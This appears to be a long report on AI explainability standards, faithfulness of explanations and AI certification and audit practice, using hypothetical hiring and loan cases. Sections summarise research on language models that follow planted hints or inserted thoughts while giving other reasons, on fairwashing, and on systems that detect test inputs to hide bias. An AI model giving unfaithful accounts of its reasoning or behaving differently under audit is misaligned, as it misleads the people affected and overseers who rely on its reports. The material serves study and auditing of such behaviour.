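A finished standard is further off. CEN had planned to submit Part 1 to enquiry by February 2025 but did so more than fifteen months late. If CEN meets its new forecast, providers will have the finished standard about six months before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The Commission also has to cite the standard in the Official Journal during that time. So far it has cited only one of the standards written for the Act, the one on quality management, on 14 October 2026.

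## Whether an explanation must match what happened inside the model

Suppose Halden starts sending applicants like Marta a paragraph that explains their scores. The official texts differ on whether that paragraph has to describe what the model actually did. ISO/IEC TS 6254 accepts a justification, which only has to be a sufficient reason for the decision. IEEE 7001 requires honest information, but an assessor checks only that the system answers "why?". A US government report goes further and makes the accuracy of explanations a separate principle.

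### NIST's four principles

The report comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, which numbers it NISTIR 8312. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accept that some AI systems need no explanations. For the others, they propose four principles:

| Principle | What it asks | How Halden could fail it |
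|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | Marta receives only the number 58 |
| Meaningful | The intended readers understand the explanation | Marta receives the hundreds of numbers into which the model converted her CV |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process | The letter blames her short time in retail, but the model penalised the gap in her employment |
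| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions its makers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough | The model scores a CV in Polish, although Halden rules out CVs that are not in English |

A system meets the explanation principle if it gives reasons, even if they are false or unintelligible. It meets the meaningful principle if readers understand those reasons. Because false reasons can still be clear, Phillips and colleagues added the explanation accuracy principle, which "imposes veracity on a system's explanations".

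*Decision accuracy*, by contrast, is whether the decision itself is right. Suppose Marta would have made an excellent store manager, so her score of 58 is a mistake. If her letter correctly attributes the score to the two years she spent caring for her father, it accurately explains a bad decision, and Halden can use it to see what to fix. The model could also correctly turn down a poor candidate while the letter gives a reason that played no part in the decision. An auditor therefore can't assess the model's explanations by measuring only how often its decisions are right.

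Making an explanation meaningful to its readers can conflict with making it accurate, because a readable explanation of a neural network leaves out most of the computation. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in detail to a colleague, more simply to an undergraduate and differently again to her parents. They let the necessary detail vary with the audience, so a short explanation can still be accurate. For example, "The gap in your employment lowered your score" can be true even though it omits nearly everything about the model. ISO/IEC allow explanations to favour comprehension over faithfulness, but they don't distinguish between leaving details out and getting them wrong.

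The NIST wording also has a weakness. According to the abstract, explanations should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. But the principle itself allows an explanation to reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process, and the report defines "process" broadly enough to include documentation and development data. Halden could argue that a truthful account of how it trained the model is enough. Phillips and colleagues clearly did not intend this, but a certifier would have to rule out that reading before using the principle as a criterion.

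NIST did not write the report for certification. In its request to start its own standard, discussed below, IEEE described the August 2020 draft as "not a formal standard". NIST does not appear to have revised the report since 2021, the date still given in its citation record. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy, so NIST had a clear principle but no agreed test for it.

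### What IEEE 2894 and P2976 ask

IEEE has two other projects on explainable AI. One of them, IEEE 2894-2024, describes an architectural framework. The board approved it in February 2024, and IEEE lists it as active. It is a *guide*, the least binding of IEEE's document types, which offers options and contains no requirements.

According to its abstract, the guide defines explainable AI, describes the types of method and the situations each one suits, and gives ways to evaluate performance. The abstract does not mention whether explanations must be true of the model. The scope of IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) refers to "tenable explanations". "Tenable" means defensible, and Nadia's bank could have defended the rent argument. The draft lists availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy as things to measure,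 but not faithfulness. Its statement of purpose does, however, call for the "underlying mechanisms" of AI systems to be transparent and understandable.

P2976 could matter more, because it is meant to become a standard with requirements that a system must meet to "be recognized as explainable". IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), the original project request, forecast a finished text by July 2024, but the standard is still a draft. In October 2025 the responsible committee recommended an extension until the end of 2027, according to IEEE's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025). The project is now titled *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

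The scope distinguishes "partially explainable" systems from "fully or strongly explainable" ones without defining either. The working group could separate the two by faithfulness. A system that gives readable reasons would count as partially explainable, and it would become fully explainable once somebody had checked those reasons against the process inside it. The group could instead use the number of decisions a system explains, but then a chatbot that gives a reason for every decision would rate highly even if nobody had checked its reasons.

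### A wrong account that predicts every decision

Behavioural accuracy is much easier to measure than faithfulness, but even an explanation that scores 100% can be unfaithful. The rule about debts and rent matched 90% of the decisions at Nadia's bank, although the model had no data on rent.

Suppose a town has 100 streets, and its council trains a model on past decisions about parking permits. The model approves applicants from twelve streets, which it identifies by name. These happen to be all the streets within 500 metres of the railway station. In its letters, the council explains, "We give permits to people who live within 500 metres of the station."

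An auditor submits one application from every street. The model approves 12 and refuses 88. Each decision matches the letter's explanation, so the explanation's behavioural accuracy is 100%. But the letter misdescribes how the model made those decisions, because the model has no information about distances.

Residents can rely on the letter until the council renames Mill Road, which is next to the station, and the model starts refusing everyone who lives there. The auditor could have found the problem by changing a street's name but not its location. Repeating her original test would not have helped, because it had already covered the whole town.

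Researchers have shown that companies could deliberately exploit the gap between an explanation and what happened inside the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Phillips and colleagues, found that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead users. Aïvodji and colleagues built simple models that closely imitated an unfair one while looking much fairer, a practice they called "fairwashing". Slack and colleagues attacked post hoc methods such as LIME, which explain a decision by feeding the model slightly altered inputs. Their system detected the altered inputs and treated them differently, which hid its bias. An auditor testing a suspect model therefore needs altered inputs that look like real ones.

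### How a model adds 36 and 59

In the best-known real example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Two paths worked in parallel. One estimated that the sum was around 92, while the other computed only the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

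When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. If their tracing method is reliable, this explanation is unfaithful. The model probably picked up its way of adding during training because it worked, and learned to explain addition from text by people who carry the 1.

In the terms of TS 6254, the reply is an excellent justification, because the schoolbook method gives 95 and every other correct sum. It does no harm to someone who only wants the total. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know when the model gets sums wrong. The engineer would look for forgotten carries, and Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying step in the model.

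### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers can detect some unfaithful explanations without looking inside the model. They add a reason for a particular answer to the input, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They tested two *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

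Young repeated the experiment with twelve models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each one 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In one hint he attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, in another he claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and in a third he claimed that somebody had stolen it from the answer key. He counted a hint as influential only if the model switched from another answer to the one in the hint. This happened in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint.

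The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. In the remaining cases, more than 3,000, they gave other reasoning for an answer they had taken from the hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time but the supposed earlier conversation only 35.5%. Larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often than smaller ones.

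These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that he counted acknowledgment more generously. He also scored every case in two ways, which gave 53.9% and 97.3% for the professor's hint, probably because a model can mention the professor without admitting that it followed him. A standard that required "90% faithfulness" without specifying the test would let a company choose the method that gives it the highest score.

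The gap is larger for people who see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the difference as systematic suppression, but part of it may arise because he told the models to select exactly one answer, and a brief reply has little room for reasons.

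Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted reasons in the chain of thought. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. That list almost always included Albert Einstein. Then they inserted a thought telling the model to leave him out, giving either an "extreme" reason (hatred of humans) or a "plausible" one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Afterwards they asked why Einstein was missing. The table shows averages over 50 such lists.

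| Model | Included the usual item: no inserted thought | Extreme thought | Plausible thought | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models typically gave respectable reasons, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields, instead of the planted one. The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 need some caution because Hao and colleagues report asking the question about all 30,000 samples, apparently including those in which the model had listed the item anyway and so had no omission to admit. This matters much less for the two Qwen models, which nearly always followed the inserted thought.

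*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary test questions without hints, which avoids the objection that planted reasons are artificial. For example, researchers might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. If the model answers yes both times and gives a different argument for each, at least one argument can't be the real basis for its answer. Models that think before answering were more faithful overall, but not entirely.

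### Explanations that help to predict a model

Self-explanations still have some value, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, read descriptions of people from seven datasets and answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two features, once with the model's explanation of its first answer and once without it.

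The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to about 37%. The average was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

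In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. All five observers had believed the stated principle and wrongly predicted that it would drive straight on again. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading. They made up between 5% and 15% of all explanations, depending on the model.

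Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. The council's letter would be perfect by that measure, since anyone who knows the 500-metre rule can predict the decision for every existing street. Predictive value is closer to a measure of behavioural accuracy. They also tested whether a model's own explanation carries extra information, by replacing it with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that it contains some information that other models lack. But the other models' explanations achieved about 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied without access to the process.

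*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own prediction changed, a kind of explanation that Nadia could use directly. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Young found hardly any effect of size, and Mayne and colleagues found none among the proprietary models. These results can all be correct, because admitting to using a hint, helping an observer and finding a change that works are different abilities.

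This makes NIST's principle hard to turn into a requirement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an "open validation problem" because researchers can't directly observe how a model decides. They instead use substitute measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a more basic criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank, that the existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than how it works inside.

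### Why readers don't notice

Unfaithful explanations would be less of a concern if people could recognise them. Much of the research on whether they can predates chatbots. In a 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they worked with tools that explain models. The data scientists were over-confident, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Applicants and patients would probably find this harder than professionals do.

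The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, cited a 2019 experiment in its comments on NIST's draft. In the experiment, 327 people used systems that detect offensive tweets. They generally trusted a system more if it was more accurate, but the accuracy of its explanations affected their trust in a more complicated way. A company therefore can't use customers' trust as evidence that its system's explanations are accurate.

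Language models may make this worse because they write fluently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. A doctor might notice flaws in an explanation of a diagnosis that a patient would accept. But she can't tell from her medical expertise whether a medically sound reason is the one the model used.

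### The case for reasons people can use

Some researchers think the concern with faithfulness misses what explanations are for. Phillips and colleagues cite Wachter and colleagues, who argue that it is enough to tell people what change would have led to a different decision, as in the sentence about Nadia's debt payments. Companies also like these *counterfactual* explanations because they can give them without revealing trade secrets.

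Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as reports on its reasoning. A model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. She can check each argument against the patient's test results, so it hardly matters whether the argument played any part in the model's computation.

That works because the doctor is judging the diagnosis. But Marta wants to know how Halden's system treated her, and she has no evidence that could confirm or refute the reason in the letter. If she suspects that the model penalises carers, she needs the rationale, just as Nadia would if her bank's model used her postcode.

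Herrewijnen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and present usefulness as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement for it. They also think language models could translate accurate technical explanations into plain language, if somebody checks the translation for omissions and invented causes.

The other common reply is that humans do no better. Phillips and colleagues review the psychological research and largely agree. People give reasons for choices they never made, wrongly report which facial features they use to recognise someone, and often seem to decide first and find reasons afterwards. If a loan officer might refuse Nadia and then unknowingly make up a reason, it seems unfair to expect more of a machine.

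NIST uses this evidence as a baseline and keeps the principle, which seems right. A loan officer's mistaken account affects only her own cases, and colleagues may disagree with her, whereas a bank that automates its letters can send the same false reason to every applicant. A model is also easier to test than a loan officer, because the bank can change one fact in Nadia's application and run it again a thousand times.

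### An experiment to find out when unfaithful explanations do harm

Most of this research measures what models disclose, how well observers predict them or how persuasive they are, rather than harm. Researchers could measure harm directly in an experiment with a model whose process they know completely, such as the scorecard at Nadia's bank, because nobody could then dispute which explanations were faithful.

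Researchers would write two explanations of each decision, one faithful and one not, and match them for length, clarity and success at predicting past decisions. They would then randomly give participants the faithful explanation, the unfaithful one or none. If people with unfaithful explanations do worse than people with faithful ones, faithfulness is worth having. The third group is essential because the unfaithful explanations have done harm only if people who get them also do worse than people who get none.

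| Task | Sign of harm |
|---|---|
| Applicants change one thing about their finances and apply again | More of them waste the effort and are refused |
| Loan officers review decisions, some of which the researchers have made wrong | They correct fewer of the wrong ones |
| Applicants decide whether to appeal against a model that secretly penalises some postcodes | Fewer victims of the penalty appeal |
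| All three groups repeat the tasks after the bank changes the model | Their results get worse than those of people with no explanation |

The results would probably differ between tasks. Applicants who want a different decision next time may do equally well with an unfaithful explanation if its advice works, and a standard could then require only that companies test the advice. An unfaithful explanation seems most likely to hurt people in appeals, because it can hide what they would complain about. If the experiment confirmed that, a standard on decisions about loans or jobs would need something like NIST's accuracy principle, worded as a requirement. Repeating the experiment with a neural network would be harder, since the researchers would first have to establish which of the two explanations was faithful.

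## What auditors and certifiers examine in practice

Suppose a supermarket chain wants independent assurance before it buys Halden's hiring system. An assessor could read Halden's documents, submit job applications and study the scores, or examine the model's weights. She would learn from the documents how Halden works and what it believes about its product, and from the tests how the product treats the applications she chose. The weights contain much of what produced Marta's 58 points, but the assessor would need a reliable way to interpret them. The certification schemes that IEEE and ISO/IEC have set up for AI rely mostly on documents.

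### IEEE CertifAIEd's criteria for transparency

CertifAIEd is IEEE's programme for certifying the ethics of AI products, with separate criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE publishes the top tier of the transparency criteria in a free document marked "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". Volunteers from fields such as law, computing, safety and auditing wrote it, and unlike IEEE 7001, it is not a consensus text. A CertifAIEd mark therefore doesn't mean that a product complies with 7001.

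The volunteers listed six *drivers*, which make transparency more likely, and three *inhibitors*, which hinder it. Each has its own requirements and list of evidence. The table gives examples.

| Goal | Example of a requirement | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: governance | Have a suitable framework for legal and ethical responsibility | Organisation chart; named posts for risk management |
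| Driver: clarity of operations | Give the public a summary of the system's design | Design specifications; operating manuals |
| Driver: awareness of interaction | Let users challenge a decision effectively | A mechanism for challenges; a human operator to talk to |
| Driver: confidence in system behavior | Make the system behave consistently in various environments | Manuals; accuracy figures; logs; audit reports |
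| Driver: control and feedback | Let users see and control how the system uses their data | Consent records; a map of points where users can opt out |
| Driver: ethical integrity | Match the system's ethical profile to company policy | Register of ethical issues; interviews with staff and clients |
| Inhibitor: behavioural obfuscation | Log behaviour that may affect third parties, and don't cover it up | Logs; disclosures; a plan of action |
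| Inhibitor: concern with liability | Put transparency ahead of legal exposure | A prior commitment from the company's lawyers |
| Inhibitor: trade secrets | Don't use trade secrets as a reason to avoid transparency | A written rationale for each compromise |

Of the 28 requirements, 26 are mandatory and two, which concern modelling the system's operation, are recommendations. All 28 apply to developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and even regulators.

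The assessment begins with a risk profile that rates the product as low, medium or high impact. The higher the impact, the more requirements the product has to meet. A high-impact product, meaning one likely to harm people's health, safety, security or welfare, has to meet them all. Halden's system would probably count as high-impact, since it affects whether people get jobs. But all 28 published requirements already apply at the lowest level, so this document doesn't show what the higher levels add. The additional requirements are presumably in the two lower tiers of criteria, which it doesn't include.

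The assessor then collects the evidence, records whether there are any critical findings against the mandatory requirements, and gives a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means the product does not meet the requirements, a 2 that it needs improvement, and a 3 that it meets the baseline, which is usually enough to pass. A 4 means it "sustains" the baseline, and a 5 means it "excels" the baseline. Particularly risky or critical elements may need more than a 3.

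The document contains no formula for the aggregate score. If Halden had an excellent manual but poor accuracy figures, one assessor might average the two and another might fail the product. Some of the drafting is also careless. One mandatory requirement is the "presence" of legal cases about the product's transparency, but the evidence column lists their absence.

### What counts as confidence in a system's behaviour

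The goal "confidence in system behavior" is the closest of the nine to the question of what a model does. IEEE describes it as "complete confidence in total system behavior", which no engineer could promise for a large neural network. The eight requirements beneath it are more modest. They include consistent behaviour, a way to detect and log deviations, corrective action, and a log of the outcome for every input. Halden might submit the following:

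| Evidence on IEEE's list | Halden's submission |
|---|---|
| Manual covering installation, behaviour under various conditions, and what users should do about deviations | A guide that warns recruiters about CVs of fewer than 150 words |
| Accuracy of each AI subsystem and of the whole system | The system found 776 of 1,000 applicants whom recruiters had invited |
| Records of how a "consensus algorithm" ran | Not applicable |
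| Tamper-proof records that support consistent behaviour | Digital fingerprints of each model version |
| Logs of inputs and outcomes, especially deviations | Applications and scores for the past two years |
| Audit reports on behaviour over time | Quarterly reports showing stable average scores |

With this evidence, an assessor could discover from the logs that scores had shifted after an update, and recruiters would know when to distrust the system. But a model that consistently took ten points off every applicant who had cared for a relative could still pass on all of it.

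The list doesn't include reasons for individual decisions, require a check on whether the system's explanations are true, or set a minimum accuracy. IEEE mentions simulation and hypothetical scenarios as ways to gain confidence, but the list doesn't include their results, and the assessor doesn't have to run the system herself. But at the higher certifier levels of IEEE 7001, she may need the source code and anything else required to repeat the maker's tests.

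Marta would benefit more from the driver on awareness, which requires that users be able to challenge a decision. But the only evidence for this is that a mechanism exists, and she would have to write her challenge without knowing why she scored 58.

### Two marks and a possible successor

IEEE divides the certification process into an enquiry, an ethics profile, an assessment and the award of the mark. The company's developers work through it with IEEE-authorised assessors. There were 167 such assessors in 28 countries in November 2024, according to the IEEE Standards Association.

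Buyers need to look closely at the logo, because IEEE now offers a lighter review whose logo could easily be mistaken for the certification logo, even side by side. An individual assessor who pays a licence fee of $999 a year can carry out what IEEE calls "a basic review" and let the company use the words "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". The company pays $499 a year to be listed in a register. IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification, and an upgrade costs $2,999.

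The transparency criteria are getting old. The document is undated, but its most recent reference is from July 2021, and IEEE's current programme page doesn't mention a newer edition. P8000.1, a planned standard for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems, may replace them. Its working group received *Joint Specification V1.0* (IEEE Standards Association, 2024), which combines CertifAIEd with a VDE specification and a framework called Positive AI. According to IEEE, the group approved a first draft of the standard on 22 April 2026. If IEEE adopts it, certifiers will have criteria that have gone through a ballot.

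### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a company's *AI management system*, not for its AI products. ISO (2025) defines such a system as the connected elements of an organisation that establish policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI. The word "system" causes confusion because here it refers to people and procedures. A company can be certified for how it manages a model even if nobody has independently tested the model.

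An audit usually has two stages. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes the first as a visit of about two days in which the auditor interviews managers, looks at the impact and life cycle of the company's AI systems, and gathers information to plan the second. In the second stage, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own procedures, normally by sampling.

At Halden, the auditor might pick version 3.2 of the model and ask for its risk assessment, its test report and the name of the manager who approved it. If Halden's procedure requires a bias test before every release and nobody ran one, she records a nonconformity. If Halden ran the test and found the 11-point gap between men and women, but a manager accepted the gap for reasons the procedure allows, she might have nothing to record.

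Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has four controls on information for interested parties. They require a company to give users the information they need, give people a way to report adverse impacts, plan how to tell users about incidents, and document its obligations to report information to others. The company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a *statement of applicability*. This rule is stricter than ISO/IEC 12792, which lets a company omit items without listing them. But Halden still decides what information users need, and it could decide that applicants need only their score.

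KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026) presents the standard as a way to achieve "trust, transparency and control". Certification can improve transparency inside a company, because somebody has to write down who is responsible for what, but outsiders may learn nothing new about the model.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certifier

A certificate's reliability also depends on the competence and independence of whoever issues it. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general. *Accreditation bodies*, which check certifiers, can use both standards as criteria.

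The final draft, from ISO (2025), guards against conflicts of interest by barring certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out these clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". An auditor can point out that Halden's bias tests could be improved but can't recommend a particular solution.

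The certifier also has to define the knowledge its people need to review applications, carry out audits and make the final decision. This includes AI methods and tools, the relevant law and the client's line of business. ISO accepts that one person may not know all of this, so the knowledge can be spread across a team. For Halden, the team would need someone who understands language processing and someone who understands recruitment.

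Other rules reflect the focus on the organisation. The certifier must have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover, though according to a note this is not product liability cover. The length of the audit depends first on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises companies to add up the hours of part-time staff and to include lawyers, IT support and outside contractors. The draft allows for other factors, but a small firm with an opaque neural network would start from a shorter audit time than a large bank with a scorecard.

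ISO does provide a link between 42001 certification and products. A certifier running a product scheme can accept a 42001 certificate as part of the evidence to avoid repeating work, but the scheme would still need tests of the product itself.

### What accreditation expects of a test

ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory that devises its own method, as anyone testing Halden's model would probably have to, must *validate* it by showing that it suits its purpose. Validation can include checking *repeatability* (whether the laboratory gets about the same result when it repeats the test under the same conditions) and *reproducibility* (whether other laboratories get about the same result). The laboratory must also evaluate the *uncertainty* of its results.

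Halden reported that 82% of the 600 men and 71% of the 400 women in its test scored at least 70. Treating these applicants as a random sample, a laboratory would calculate the 95% uncertainty of the gap like this:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 600 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 400) ≈ 0.054

The gap is therefore 11 points, plus or minus 5.4. If the supermarket's contract allowed a gap of at most 10 points, the laboratory couldn't be sure whether Halden had broken it. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a *decision rule* for such cases, which states how the laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it reports a pass or fail. The laboratory could also test more people, but it would need four times as many to halve the uncertainty.

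Tests of explanations are much further from meeting these expectations. Young's results, for example, depended heavily on how he scored the answers. A laboratory would have to choose one way of scoring, show that it measures what the client wants to know, and check whether other laboratories get similar figures. It would also have to ask each question more than once, because a chatbot may answer differently the second time. Both schemes would be stronger if they required accredited tests. Under the published CertifAIEd criteria, Halden's accuracy figure can count as evidence even if Halden measured it itself.

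### Why some researchers want auditors to have the weights

The best-known case for deeper access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish several kinds of access, which would let an auditor do different things at Halden:

| Access | What the auditor gets | A use at Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs she submits | Submit Marta's application with and without the gap in employment |
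| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations | See whether women's CVs produce different internal numbers from men's |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Search systematically for small changes to a CV that swing the score |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Check whether past recruiters already penalised gaps |

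Their main argument is that an auditor can submit only a tiny fraction of all possible CVs and has to guess which ones might reveal a problem. If she submits 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no serious errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. If Halden scores a million applicants a year, that still allows for up to about 1,000 serious errors annually. This estimate holds only if future applicants resemble her sample and she recognises an error when she sees one.

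With the weights, an auditor could calculate *gradients*, which show how a CV's score would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent the CV. She could then use the gradients to direct her search instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, by developing them on open models and then transferring them.

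They also argue that black-box tests can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still be biased in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs for just those cases. If Halden had added a filter that corrected the scores afterwards, the auditor would see only the corrected scores. Black-box methods for explaining decisions often fail to identify the inputs that caused them. This matters if an auditor wants to check letters like Marta's.

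Casper and colleagues also give an example of how internal evidence could show that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. By asking questions, she can only look for cases of this. With access to the model's internal representations, she can try to train a classifier to tell from them whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This result isn't conclusive, because she may have trained a poor classifier. The paper describes such methods as imperfect.

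### The case for testing behaviour

Most product certification works without this kind of insight. To certify a car seat, a laboratory crashes it and measures the forces on a dummy. The certifier then inspects the factory to check that later products match the ones tested. Regulators have approved drugs based on clinical trials even when nobody fully understood how the drugs worked. Behavioural tests together with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be a reasonable counterpart for AI.

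*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. This access gives them concrete evidence about the particular system and lets them use the same test on a scorecard or a neural network. They can also easily query an AI system thousands of times, whereas testers can crash a given car seat only once. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about which level of access to start from.

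TÜV AUSTRIA's (2025) audit catalogue for safety-critical AI includes requirements for functional reliability, secure software development and ethics. *certAInty* (Denzel, Forster and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss project that drew on 38 standards and identified 95 techniques for measuring attributes such as robustness, security and explainability. A related paper, *AI Assessment in Practice*, describes how to build such assessments into a developer's everyday tools so that compliance continues after the first one.

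Behavioural tests can also answer some questions about causes. An auditor could take 500 real applications, add a two-year gap to each and compare the scores. If the scores fell by an average of nine points, she would know without seeing the weights that the model penalises gaps.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far, however, in calling black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. An AI system could do the same, as Slack and colleagues showed with their attack on explanation methods. But the case also supports behavioural testing, since researchers in West Virginia exposed the discrepancy without the source code, by measuring exhaust emissions on ordinary roads.

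Another weakness of the comparison with physical products is that nobody has a theory of neural networks equivalent to the physics of a car seat. Engineers can predict how the seat will behave in a slightly different crash, but a neural network can produce very different outputs from two nearly identical inputs.

The choice between testing a model's behaviour and analysing its network depends largely on whether the auditor already suspects something. If she suspects that a hiring model penalises gaps in employment, a paired test is cheaper and more convincing than an analysis of the network. But she may never think to test whether the model penalises the names of certain sports clubs. With access to the weights and training data, she would have a better chance of noticing this and could then confirm it with a paired test. For a decision as important as hiring, a certificate that rests only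 on manuals and procedures seems too weak, and behavioural tests should be the minimum.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have understandable reasons to deny auditors direct access to their models. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for, and a leaked model could help criminals. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 claim to the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and they call it unsubstantiated. Google's claim is more plausible for source code than for weights, because a neural network's code reveals little about what the network has learned.

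Casper and colleagues answer the objection that audits create security risks with measures that other industries already use. An auditor could run analyses through an interface that prevents copying of the model's weights, or develop them on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors handle secrets under confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

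The interface is the hardest of these to get right. Some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model, so the company needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle the disputes. A secure room is simpler but more expensive. For a small company like Halden, the practical obstacles are modest. The language model inside its product is open-source, so an auditor can already examine it without permission, and could examine the rest of the product on a computer in Halden's office.

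To show that it meets CertifAIEd's rule on trade secrets, a company provides a document explaining why it made the compromises it did. Halden could therefore withhold its weights from the assessor and still pass with a well-argued page. Casper and colleagues propose a more modest step that certifiers could take immediately, disclosing what access the auditor had and what methods she used. A supermarket could then tell a certificate based on interviews from one based on 3,000 test applications.

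### How many certificates and how many opened models

There is no reliable public total for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 management standards, with counts ranging from 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 on quality to 26 for the least common, but it omits ISO/IEC 42001. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), the next edition counts accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025. That edition may be the best place to look for a first official figure.

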